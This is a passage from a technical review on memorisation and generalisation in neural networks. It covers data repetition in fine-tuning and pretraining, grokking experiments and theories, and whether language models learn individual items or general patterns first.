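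The first copy was trained on fewer problems than the second and on the same texts repeatedly, so either difference could have caused the damage. The third copy was trained on the same 579 problems as the first, just as often and in the same order, but with a different correct solution each time. It lost nothing, so the damage came from repeating the texts. This is better evidence about cause than most comparisons of epochs, because the problems and the number of updates were the same.

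Sheikh found that the effect went in the same direction in repeated runs, in a larger model, in a model from another developer and on an arithmetic task, but its size varied a lot. In the harsher test, the additional loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across sets of repeated solutions. Three passes over the solutions did little damage to the 9-billion-parameter model, while about eight did a lot.

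### Why a new adapter protects the model

The reasoning training of Sheikh's models adjusted only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights fixed. The adapter adds the product of two small matrices, $UV$, to each large weight matrix it covers. In the experiment above, the further epoch continued to train the same adapter.

People who receive a finished model often start a new adapter, after the developer has merged the old one into the original weights. When Sheikh did this, a further epoch did not harm the copy trained on repeated solutions. It had 96.2% accuracy afterwards, compared with 95.2% for the copy that had seen each solution once.

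The proposed explanation resembles the one for faster learning on small datasets. A change in $V$ moves the model's weights further when $U is larger, and vice versa. Training on repeated solutions had roughly doubled the size of the $U$ matrices compared with training on each solution once, and later updates moved the model's weights about 1.6 times as far. Giving each copy a new adapter removes this difference, because new adapters all start at the same small size.

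It doesn't remove all of the fragility. In the harsher test with a new adapter, accuracy still fell to 86.4% for the copy trained on repeated solutions, against 95.1% for the one that had seen each solution once, so something in the merged weights must also be fragile. Mixing a little of the old data into later training also helped partly. When the original solutions made up about 6% of each batch, the additional loss in a gentler test fell from 13.1 points to 1.1.

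The lost performance also came back quickly. After the harsher test, Sheikh trained the damaged copy on correct solutions to problems it had never seen. Five updates closed 98% of the gap to the copy that had seen each solution once. Twenty updates on reasoning with almost no mathematics in it worked as well. The model had kept its mathematical ability and mostly lost the habit of finishing its reasoning.

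These experiments concern an ability the model already had. Sheikh also tried to teach it a new one, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, which it initially got right only 0.2% of the time. After the same number of updates, the copy trained on repeated solutions solved 37.9% of new problems, while the copy that had seen each solution once solved 66.3%. The copy given new solutions each time it revisited a problem scored in between.

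This supports the idea that repeating a few solutions works best for drawing out what a pretrained model can already do. But the evidence comes from only one artificial task, and Charton and Kempe found that repetition also helped small transformers learn arithmetic from scratch. Their successful training sets contained millions of examples, compared with Sheikh's few hundred, so their models had much more variety to learn from.

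### Repeated text in pretraining

In pretraining, new text is normally better than repeated text, and researchers mostly ask how much worse repetition is. The latest measurements are from September 2026. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on between 1 and 16 epochs of web text and compared each with models that had seen every token only once. They define the value of a repeated token as

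$$\eta=\frac{U_{\text{eq}}-U}{D-U}$$

where $U$ is the number of different tokens, $D$ is the total number including repeats, and $U_{\text{eq}}$ is the number of new tokens that would give the same loss in a single epoch. Suppose a model trains for four epochs on 1 billion tokens and ends up as good as one that trained on 3.4 billion new ones. The 3 billion repeated tokens did the work of 2.4 billion new ones, so $\eta$ is 0.8.

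A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new text. The average value of all the repeats fell to half that of new text after four or five epochs when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when it used 300. This refines a well-known 2023 result by Muennighoff and others that about four epochs are nearly as good as new data.

Larger models can make less use of repetition if the amount of text stays the same. With 1 billion different tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters after about four. Chai and Xiong summarise the cost of repetition, compared with the same amount of training on new text, as

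$$\Delta L\approx0.0203\,z^{1.07},\qquad z=\frac{(R-1)N}{U}$$

where $R$ is the number of epochs, $N$ the number of parameters and $U$ the number of different tokens. The loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits that the model needs to encode each byte of new text. For 100 million parameters and 500 million tokens, the cost is about 0.012 after four epochs and 0.066 after 16. A model three times as large would already lose about 0.038 after four.

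Too much repetition can be worse than not repeating at all. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than one epoch on the same text. Older formulas for predicting loss can't represent this, because they assume that repeating a token never raises the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that such formulas explained about 63% of the variation in loss across its multi-epoch runs, while a formula with a simple added penalty for repetition explained 95%.

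Unlike in the arithmetic experiments, repeating a small part of the training text can harm a language model. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, took 10% of the training tokens from repeated documents and varied how often each document appeared, while keeping the total amount of training fixed. A model with 344 million parameters did worst when it saw each repeated document about 100 to 150 times. It then predicted new text only as well as a model trained with two thirds of the computation and no repeats.

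The damage peaked at an intermediate point and was smaller when fewer documents were repeated more often or more documents were repeated less often. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simple linear regression, where a model with limited capacity can fit the repeated examples better at the expense of the others. The harm therefore doesn't require anything specific to language models.

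The training schedule also affects how much repetition a model tolerates. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that data could be repeated more times if the learning rate stayed high for longer, and suggests that models fit individual examples more closely once the rate is low. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that a smaller target dataset added late in pretraining could be repeated up to 32 times before the model overfit.

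Part of the contrast with fine-tuning comes from what researchers measure. They usually judge pretraining by how well a model predicts new text. Repetition also made prediction worse in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, where loss on held-out solutions rose even as the models solved more problems. Chai and Xiong measured only loss, so their results don't show whether problem solving would suffer too. Another difference is that pretraining has to supply broad knowledge, and repeated text contains no new facts. In fine-tuning, a model that already has the knowledge may need only a few solutions, shown often enough, to start using it.

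## Grokking: when generalisation follows memorisation

In grokking, the delayed improvement seen in the two-hop experiment, the network learns to answer new cases only long after it has memorised its training examples. This looks like a clear case of memorisation leading to generalisation, but memorisation could also come first simply because it is faster.

### The first experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97. For example, 60 + 50 = 13, because 110 leaves a remainder of 13. Division undoes multiplication, and 2 × 49 = 98 leaves a remainder of 1, so 1 ÷ 2 = 49. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations.

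In the best-known run, it trained on a random half of the 9,312 possible division problems:

| Training steps | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | about chance |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | barely above chance |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

By the end of training, the network had seen each training problem about 110,000 times. The generalisation gap fell from close to 1 early in training to close to 0 at the end, and the average memorisation score fell with it. The final network still answered its training problems correctly, but it would have got almost any one of them right even if that problem had been left out of training.

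The delay depended on the amount of data. In a related task, when the training set covered 25% to 30% of all problems, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and held-out problems rose at closer to the same time. Memorising did not guarantee generalisation. On the formula $x^3+xy^2+y$, the network fitted its training data but did not generalise in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the cases.

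### How the general solution grows

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113.

The network had learned to add by rotating. On a clock face, one can find 9 + 5 by moving the hour hand to 9 and then five hours further, which leaves it at 2. The network likewise represents numbers as angles on a circle and combines the angles with standard trigonometric formulas. It then gives each possible answer $c$ to the sum $a+b$ a score of roughly

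$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ is a frequency and $\alpha_k$ its weight. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would get 0.998, almost as much. The network used five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores well on one of them generally scores worse on others.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for this circuit (the part of the network that does the calculation) earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies from the network's outputs to see how much its answers on the training data relied on them. They also kept only those frequencies to see how well the circuit performed alone.

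| Phase | Epochs | Accuracy on new sums | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | low | it fits the training sums without the circuit |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low | the circuit grows and takes over the training sums |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | rises to nearly 100% | weight decay removes the memorised part |

The circuit therefore formed gradually, well before accuracy jumped. Memorised answers can hide such a circuit. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer to a new sum a score of 3, but the memorised part gives a wrong answer a score of 5, so the network gets the sum wrong. If the scores later change to 4 and 2, the network gets it right, although the circuit has improved only a little.

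### Why the memorised solution gives way

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the cleanup by the cost of each solution. With weight decay, training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{prediction}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the norm of the network's weights. A network that already answers every training problem correctly can still lower the first term by making its scores larger, and so its answers more confident. But larger scores require larger weights, which raises the second term. The best compromise relies mostly on the circuit that produces large scores from small weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one.

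A memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional example, while a general circuit needs the same amount for any number of examples. Suppose that memorising takes 1 unit of weight per example and the general circuit takes 500 units in total. Memorising then needs less weight with 300 examples, and the general circuit needs less with 3,000. Varma and colleagues checked this by training networks on random labels, which they can only memorise. To produce equally large scores, these networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but networks that used the trigonometric circuit did not.

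They also simulated grokking with two lookup tables, a general one that was correct on all inputs and a memorising one that was correct only on the training data. Grokking appeared when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn. When both were learned equally fast, test loss fell with training loss. Nothing passes from the memorising table to the general one in this simulation, so the whole pattern of grokking can appear without memorisation contributing to generalisation.

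The theory also predicted a reversal, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They took networks with perfect test accuracy and continued training them on a small part of their original data. Below a critical dataset size, test accuracy fell almost to zero, because memorising had become the more efficient solution. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted. Near the critical size, a few runs settled at an intermediate accuracy, in one case 83%.

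The memorising circuit doesn't always disappear completely. In the simplified model of Varma and colleagues, it can vanish or survive in a weaker form. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes an experiment by Doshi and others in which networks memorised some corrupted labels and still generalised. Pruning the relevant neurons reduced the memorisation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, still explains grokking in these terms. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the best-known run of Power and colleagues didn't use it. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found that networks could grok without any such penalty once a change to the loss prevented rounding errors from halting their progress. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent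 has a similar but weaker tendency to favour efficient solutions.

### A race between two processes

If networks had to memorise before they could generalise, those with enough capacity to memorise should always do so first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that many do not. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of all division problems modulo a prime $p$, and timed two processes:

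- The generalisation time, $T_{\text{gen}}$, is the number of epochs until the model gets 99% of held-out division problems right.
- The memorisation time, $T_{\text{mem}}$, is the number of epochs until the same kind of model gets 99% of its training examples right on an equally large dataset with random labels.

Song and Ye measured the grokking delay as the number of epochs between reaching 99% accuracy on the training problems and reaching 98% on the held-out ones. They counted a model size as grokking consistently only if all ten runs had a delay.

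The smallest models learned neither the training problems nor the held-out ones. Larger models generalised with no delay, and still larger ones memorised first and generalised later.

The middle regime included models with more than enough capacity to memorise the training set. With $p=107$, the training set has 5,671 problems. Storing each answer as an arbitrary symbol takes about 6.8 bits, so storing them all takes about 38,400 bits. Song and Ye estimated that their models could hold about 0.785 bits per parameter, so roughly 49,000 parameters should be enough. Yet at about 137,000 parameters, at least one of the ten runs still generalised without a delay.

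Speed explains this better than capacity. Both processes get faster as models grow, but memorisation speeds up more sharply at first. For $p=107$, the formulas that Song and Ye fitted to their measurements give roughly these times:

| Parameters | Epochs to memorise random labels | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 | 660 | 190 |
| 200,000 | 130 | 130 |
| 400,000 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 million | 3 | 2 |

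Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times became equal predicted almost perfectly which primes needed larger models to grok consistently (a rank correlation of 0.988), and did so better than capacity alone. But it was always too high, and grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller.

The formulas also predict an upper limit on the model sizes at which grokking occurs, as the last row of the table shows, though that row extrapolates far beyond the sizes at which Song and Ye timed memorisation. Memorisation takes at least a few epochs, so in very large models generalisation should no longer take longer than memorisation. Grokking should therefore occur only within a range of model sizes. A larger prime means more problems to memorise, which narrows the range until it disappears at a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193).

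Results at larger primes supported the trend but not the exact limit. Song and Ye still found five model sizes that grokked consistently at the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Individual runs could still grok beyond the limit, and 30 of the 190 runs at the prime 199 had a delay.

Song and Ye note that $T_{\text{gen}}$ may include some memorisation, because a model can memorise and generalise at the same time while it learns division. Their main comparison uses only ten primes, and predicting exact sizes requires a new calibration for each training setting. Their tests of deeper models and of different initial weights were inconclusive.

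The experiments measured training accuracy with dropout randomly disabling parts of the network, but measured held-out accuracy with dropout off. This makes training accuracy look lower, so some models that seemed to generalise immediately may have memorised the training data slightly before generalising. On random labels, scoring without dropout made memorisation appear two to fourteen times faster, which would move the point where memorisation and generalisation times are equal. Near that point, the shortest delays were only a few epochs, much shorter than the delay in the first experiment.

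Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a network must memorise its whole training set before it can generalise, because models with enough capacity to memorise the whole set often learned the general rule first.

### What happens when capacity runs out

Morris and colleagues studied a related competition, but over storage space instead of time. They use "unintended memorisation" to mean the bits a model stores about its particular training data beyond what their reference model can predict, as distinct from what the model learns about such data in general.

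They measured capacity by training models on random sequences, which have no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. As they added sequences, the total information a model stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. They divided each model's maximum by its number of parameters to get the estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

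Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised its average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision did not store additional data. The estimate is a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to store the data. Capacity also varies between transformers. Song and Ye got their much lower figure of 0.785 from models trained with dropout and strong weight decay.

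Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text. With small datasets, the models stored more information about the specific texts as the dataset grew. Once the dataset exceeded a model's capacity, unintended memorisation fell and the model predicted new text better. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages word for word no more often than unseen passages, so general skill at prediction could account for all of these completions.

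They call this change grokking, but it occurs across separate models trained on increasingly large datasets, not during a single long run. It coincides with double descent, in which test loss peaks when the dataset is about as large as the model's capacity. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each text separately has to share information between texts, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

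On this explanation, generalisation begins when a network runs out of room to memorise, which suggests that the two compete. However, a larger dataset also provides more evidence about language, which could improve predictions even if the network had room to spare. Full capacity also can't explain grokking over the course of training. The network that Power and colleagues trained had about 400,000 parameters, enough to store its 4,656 training answers many times over, and it still learned the general rule.

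### How early fitting could help

The best theoretical argument that memorisation supports generalisation comes from Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. It concerns a network with two layers. The hidden layer turns each problem into a set of features, and the output layer combines them into an answer. The hidden layer learns from a gradient that is, in simplified form,

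$$G=(Y-FV)\,V^\top$$

where $Y$ contains the right answers, $F$ the features and $V$ the output weights. The first factor is the network's error, and the second carries it back to the hidden layer.

At first the output weights are random, so the gradient is mostly noise. The output layer then starts to memorise the training answers using the random features it has. As it does, its weights come to reflect which features go with which answers, and the gradient begins to push problems with the same answer towards similar features. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 and 90 + 20 both equal 13, so their features move closer together. According to Tian, this is how the network begins to discover general features, and the initial memorisation "has to happen before feature learning".

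Weight decay also contributes to grokking by keeping a small error in place. Without it, the output layer can fit the answers so well that the error, and with it the gradient, disappears before the hidden layer has learned much. In Tian's experiment with 2,016 sums modulo 71, the network grokked with a little weight decay but not without it.

But in this theory the useful gradient appears as soon as the output weights start to reflect the answers, long before they fit every example, so the network doesn't have to finish memorising. Tian tested this by starting the output weights at zero, which removes their initial noise. The networks learned general features sooner, about ten times sooner in some deeper networks. Tian also describes early feature learning, with little gap between training and test accuracy, as a very good outcome. The theory therefore supports a role for early fitting, but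 not for the long period in which a network has memorised everything and still fails on new problems.

### Removing the memorising phase

Several experiments prevent the delay between memorisation and generalisation. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed the transformer before training so that its internal vectors always had length 1 and could encode information only in their direction. On addition and multiplication modulo 113, training and test accuracy rose together from the start, although the networks trained on only 30% of the problems. Making the network attend equally to every input symbol, instead of learning where to attend, also removed the delay.

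Both changes build in part of the solution. Vectors of fixed length suit a calculation based on angles, and equal attention suits operations such as addition, where the order of the numbers doesn't matter. Yildirim therefore tried fixed-length vectors on a task where order does matter, combining two rearrangements of five objects. The networks fitted their training data perfectly but did not generalise in any run. The memorising phase can therefore be avoided in some tasks, but how to avoid it depends on the task.

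This fits a formula for the delay by Truong and others (2026), which Yildirim cites:

$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}}\;\propto\;\frac1\gamma\,\ln\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{general}}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks the network. The delay is proportional to $\ln 4\approx1.4$ if the memorising solution has four times the squared norm of the general one, and zero if the norms are equal. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) found a case with no delay in a task where the answer depends on three of 20 inputs. The norm was no larger when the network first fitted its training data than after it had generalised, and training and held-out accuracy reached 99% together.

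*ExPLAIND* (2025) took a transformer that had memorised its training sums by about step 800 and generalised by step 1,939. It copied some of the transformer's middle layers into a new network and left the other weights random. The new network generalised within 200 steps, without a memorising phase, and copying the attention layer alone also worked. This shows that a network with suitable features doesn't need to memorise the answers first. But the features came from a network that had memorised, so the experiment can't show whether they could have formed without memorisation.

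In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) first trained a weaker model, then transferred only its embeddings (the vectors that represent the input symbols) to the main model. This removed the delay between memorisation and generalisation in several tasks, and they proved that it does so for one artificial task.

A delayed jump in accuracy may not require a memorising solution. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports such a jump in networks that had learned only part of a pattern. Test error stayed well above training error until the network learned another part, when both fell abruptly. On this view, what looks like memorisation in some experiments may be incomplete learning of the general rule.

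Most of this evidence comes from small networks and tasks with an exact rule. *Omnigrok* (2022) also produced grokking with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required an unusual set-up. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found no single moment in language model pretraining when a model had memorised most of its data and then began to generalise. The model memorised different groups of texts at different times, and its performance on related tasks improved later, after a longer delay for harder material.

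## Whether language models learn items or patterns first

In grokking, a network memorises its training answers long before it learns the rule behind them. If models build general knowledge from stored examples, this order should be normal, and a language model should learn how particular words and sentences behave before it learns the patterns they share.

This prediction comes from research on how children learn to talk. *Construction Grammar For Kids* (Tomasello, 2006) describes four stages. At about 14 months, children use expressions such as "Lemme-see" as unanalysed wholes. At about 18 months they combine words, as in "Birdie fly". Soon afterwards they start to mark who did what to whom, but separately for each verb. Only later do they use constructions that apply to whole classes of verbs. Tomasello kept a diary of his daughter's speech and found that her use of each verb developed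 separately. When she learned to say where something happened with one verb, she did not automatically do so with other suitable verbs. Her early grammar seemed to contain categories like "hitter" and "thing hit" instead of subject and object.

Other researchers predict the opposite, that children have abstract categories early and use them to learn individual words. *The role of abstract syntactic knowledge in language acquisition*, a reply to Tomasello, argues that cautious speech is weak evidence against such categories. A child with a general category of verbs might still avoid using a new verb in a construction she has never heard it in.

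These predictions are easier to test on a language model than on a child, because researchers can save copies of the model throughout training and check what each copy has learned.

### Patterns before noise

Early evidence from image classifiers suggested that networks learn patterns first. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replaced 20% to 80% of the labels in two image collections with random ones. Accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as the networks fitted the random ones. The networks had learned what the images in each class had in common before they memorised the random labels.

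This is probably because examples of a pattern reinforce each other. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of cats, 800 of them labelled "cat" and the rest labelled at random. A change that helps the network recognise cats reduces its error on 800 photographs, while a change that fits one wrong label reduces it on only one.

In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained 100 copies of a network for a single epoch and recorded which of 1,000 images each copy got right. Nearly every copy got certain real images right and certain others wrong. When random noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. If the networks had begun by storing images one at a time, no real image should have been much easier than another.

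They also checked how often a change to an image too small for a person to notice would alter the network's answer. Such changes altered the answer much more often as the network moved on to fitting the random labels, which suggests that it needed a more complicated rule to fit them.

These results only weakly test whether networks build patterns from stored items. Arpit and colleagues define memorisation as whatever networks do when they train on noise, and nobody expects a network to build a useful pattern from wrong labels. The network might still have learned to recognise cats by first storing a few correctly labelled examples. Testing that requires comparing how well a network has learned a pattern with how well it has learned the individual items that fit it.

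### Verb classes in GPT-2

In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) made this comparison with verbs. English speakers expect somebody who could receive a book after "gave the book to the" and a place after "walked to the". The model they studied, GPT-2 small, could learn these expectations for each verb separately or for a whole class of verbs at once.

They used 35 verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", and 36 verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk", in nearly 3,800 sentence beginnings that ended in "to the". Two smaller classes of 16 verbs each took "with the": verbs like "speak" and "meet", and verbs like "spray" and "load". For each verb, they averaged the model's predictions for the next word over all the sentences with that verb. They then measured how much the predictions $P$ and $Q$ for two verbs differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

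$$D(P,Q)=H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. The divergence is 0 if the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

Jian and Manning used this number in two ways. They counted a verb as belonging to its class once it differed significantly less from verbs in that class than from verbs in the other. They took a rise in the average divergence within a class as evidence that the model had learned something about individual verbs.

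The classes of giving and motion verbs separated about 50 steps before verbs within a class began to differ. In the two smaller classes, both changes began at the same time. Individual differences did not come first in any class. By step 300 of 400,000, the larger classes were already clearly distinct, while verbs within each class kept diverging until the end of training.

Jian and Manning found similar results for two kinds of grammar. The model learned which verbs need an object, and how relative clauses such as "the person that they sold the land to" work, for whole classes of verbs at once. It learned relative clauses at different times for different classes, by about step 950 for the typical verb like "speak" and by about step 1,900 for the typical verb of giving. This resembles Tomasello's separate timetables, except that here each timetable covered a class of verbs instead of a single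 verb.

To see what a learner that only stores items would do, Jian and Manning counted which words occurred near each verb in GPT-2's training text and compared the verbs by these counts. Differences between individual verbs appeared first, and verb classes emerged only after they had counted much more text, which is the opposite of GPT-2's order. They concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards learning abstractions first.

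An "item" in this study is a verb, which may occur in thousands of training sentences. Knowing how "give" differs from "sell" is more specific than knowing about verbs of giving in general, but it isn't the same as memorising a training example. The experiment therefore tests whether specific knowledge comes before general knowledge, which is a broader question than whether memorisation comes first.

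### Memorisers that seem to learn patterns first

In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) argue that the order of these two changes doesn't reveal how a model learns. They simulated learners that keep a separate record for each verb and transfer nothing between verbs. In many cases, these learners also seemed to learn classes first.

The simulation had 71 verbs in two classes and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words. Some of these were preferred by every verb, some only by verbs in the same class, and the rest were specific to that verb. One of the learners starts by treating all words as equally likely and moves smoothly towards each verb's true distribution $P_v$:

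$$\hat P_v=(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{Uniform}+\alpha\cdot P_v$$

As learning proceeds, $\alpha$ rises from nearly 0 to 1. Houghton and Kapatsinski ran this learner 5,400 times with different settings. It learned classes first in 85% of runs and individual verbs first in 12%. In the remaining 3%, neither came first.

The result comes from the way the two changes are measured. The test for classes is relative, because verbs only have to differ more from the other class than from their own. The test for individual verbs is absolute, because the average divergence within a class has to exceed 0.01. Suppose that early in learning the divergence is 0.001 between verbs of the same class and 0.002 between verbs of different classes. The classes already pass their test, but the individual verbs are far below their threshold. Later both divergences are ten times larger, 0.01 and 0.02, and the individual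 verbs reach their threshold too. The learner appears to have acquired the classes first, although both differences were there from the start and grew at the same rate.

A second learner counts words as they occur, much like the comparison that Jian and Manning used. To avoid giving unseen words a probability of zero, it adds a constant $k$ to every count:

$$\hat P_v(t)=\frac{\text{count of word }t\text{ after verb }v+k}{n+1{,}000\,k}$$

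where $n$ is the number of words observed after that verb. If $k$ is 0.01, a single observation makes the observed word 101 times as likely as any other. Verbs then differ sharply at first, depending on which words happened to follow them. If $k$ is 1, the observed word becomes only twice as likely as the others, so chance differences matter much less. Changing $k$ was enough to reverse the order:

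| $k$ | Classes first | Individual verbs first | Tie or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 13% |

This also weakens the evidence from the count-based comparison. Jian and Manning set $k$ to 0.5. When Houghton and Kapatsinski made some verbs much more frequent than others, as they are in real text, classes won more often than individual verbs only once $k$ reached about 3 to 5. The comparison may therefore have shown individual verbs first only because its $k$ was small, although values from an artificial vocabulary of 1,000 words don't transfer directly to real text.

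The simulation only approximates the original experiment. Jian and Manning used a figure of 0.01 only for relative clauses, and they describe the change for verb classes only as an increase in divergence. The same problem can still arise, because an increase has to be large enough to notice. The order also depended on the artificial data. When verbs in a class shared few preferred words and the strength of their preferences varied a lot, the smooth learner showed classes first in only 3% of runs.

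Houghton and Kapatsinski accept that GPT-2 may still learn abstractions first, but they give reason to doubt that the order of the two changes shows how the model learns. By the same reasoning, if individual verbs had diverged first, this would not have shown that GPT-2 builds classes out of them.

They also suggest that transformers may resemble learners with a high $k$, because a transformer's prediction for a word combines what it has seen of that word with averages for similar words. But this averaging transfers information between words, which the simulated learners cannot do. Houghton and Kapatsinski reply that such averaging needn't involve a separate abstract category. They doubt the distinction is even well defined for neural networks, since part of what a model knows about "give" is what "give" shares with "sell".

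Testing on new verbs would separate the two kinds of learner better. A learner that keeps a separate record for each verb can't predict anything about a verb it has never seen, while a learner with a general category could place a new verb in it after a sentence or two.

### Seen and unseen sentences

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (September 2026), Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott trained small transformers on an artificial language and tested them on new cases throughout training. The language had 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence had one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, and a word from the sixth category at the beginning or the end. The models trained on half of the possible combinations of A to E words and were tested on some of the rest.

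In this language one can calculate how well a model could predict a sentence from the grammar alone. A model that knows nothing needs about 35.4 bits to encode six words from a vocabulary of 60. A model that knows the grammar needs 1 bit for the position of the extra word and $\log_2 10$ bits for each of the six words:

$$1+6\log_2 10\approx20.9\text{ bits}$$

If a model needs fewer bits than this to encode the sentences it trained on, it must have learned which sentences were in its training set.

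All three models first improved on seen and unseen sentences together, approaching 20.9 bits on both. The smallest stayed near that level, while the two larger models began to encode seen sentences in fewer bits and unseen ones in more. The largest changed most, and by the end of training it gave almost every training sentence a higher probability than a typical unseen sentence. Yet even a model that gave all its probability to the training sentences would save an average of only one bit on each, because the training set contained half of all grammatical sentences.

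Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the account by Morris and colleagues, in which a model starts to generalise when it runs out of room to memorise. That account does not fit the largest model, which learned the grammar before it memorised its training sentences. The model had room to memorise them, since it later did so to a large extent. The two sets of measurements don't directly contradict each other, however, because Morris and colleagues based their account on separate models trained on datasets of different sizes.

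In another experiment, the models learned a language in which type M words always precede type N words, and type P words always precede type Q words. Wang and colleagues gave the models artificial words, made by blending the average internal vectors of M words and P words. Within a few hundred updates, the models predicted N words after blends close to the M average and Q words after blends close to the P average. These blends had never occurred in training, so the models had learned something about the categories as a whole. Much later, the largest model lost this ability. It gave N words a low probability even after the exact M average, although it still predicted fairly well after real M words.

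These languages make early generalisation easy because all the words in a category behave identically and each occurs in dozens of training sentences or more. Real text, by contrast, also contains names and quotations that a model cannot predict from word categories. Late memorisation might also have done less harm if the models had been trained with weight decay, as is more usual.

### Memorised passages in ordinary text

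A second study from September 2026 found that models start to memorise real text very early in training. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and saved copies from throughout training. They chose 64 passages that the finished model could continue word for word for 32 tokens. Half of these occurred more than five times in the training data, and the other half at most five times. For comparison, they chose 64 passages that were repeated about as often but that the model could not reproduce.

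In the model with 1 billion parameters, the often-repeated memorised passages became easier to predict than the comparison passages after 256 training steps. The rarer memorised passages did so after about 1,000 steps, still within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, nearly twice the share in the comparison passages. It learned basic grammar over the same period. Its score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, levelled off at around 5,000 to 10,000 steps. Eichin and colleagues conclude that memorisation happens "during or even before" the model develops basic linguistic ability.

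The evidence better supports the view that the model memorises while it learns grammar than that it memorises first. Its grammar score rose until levelling off at step 10,000, so it was already learning grammar while it memorised. Much of the 80% must also come from general skill, because the model predicted over 40% of the tokens even in passages it never memorised. The researchers also selected the memorised passages by looking at the finished model, and those passages may have been easier to predict from the start. If so, the model would have predicted them better than the others before it had stored much about them individually.

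Full reproduction took longer, and halfway through training the model could reproduce only about half of the passages it would eventually memorise. But as early as step 10,000, a simple classifier that used the model's loss and the effects of training updates on each passage could correctly predict, for 91% of passages, whether the model would memorise them.

The same analysis suggests why some passages need many repeats. Updates from the rest of the training data tended to undo what the model had stored about the often-repeated passages, especially in its lower layers, so it had to keep relearning them. These updates interfered little with the rarer memorised passages. General learning in these models therefore continues alongside item learning and sometimes erases item knowledge, so item knowledge doesn't simply accumulate first and then become more general.

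### When recall depends on reasoning

Even a clear order of learning wouldn't show that what a model learns later depends on what it learned first. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested dependence more directly by disrupting part of a model's reasoning and checking whether it became worse at recalling what it had memorised. They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks in which 5% of the training answers were wrong. A model could fit those answers only by memorising them.

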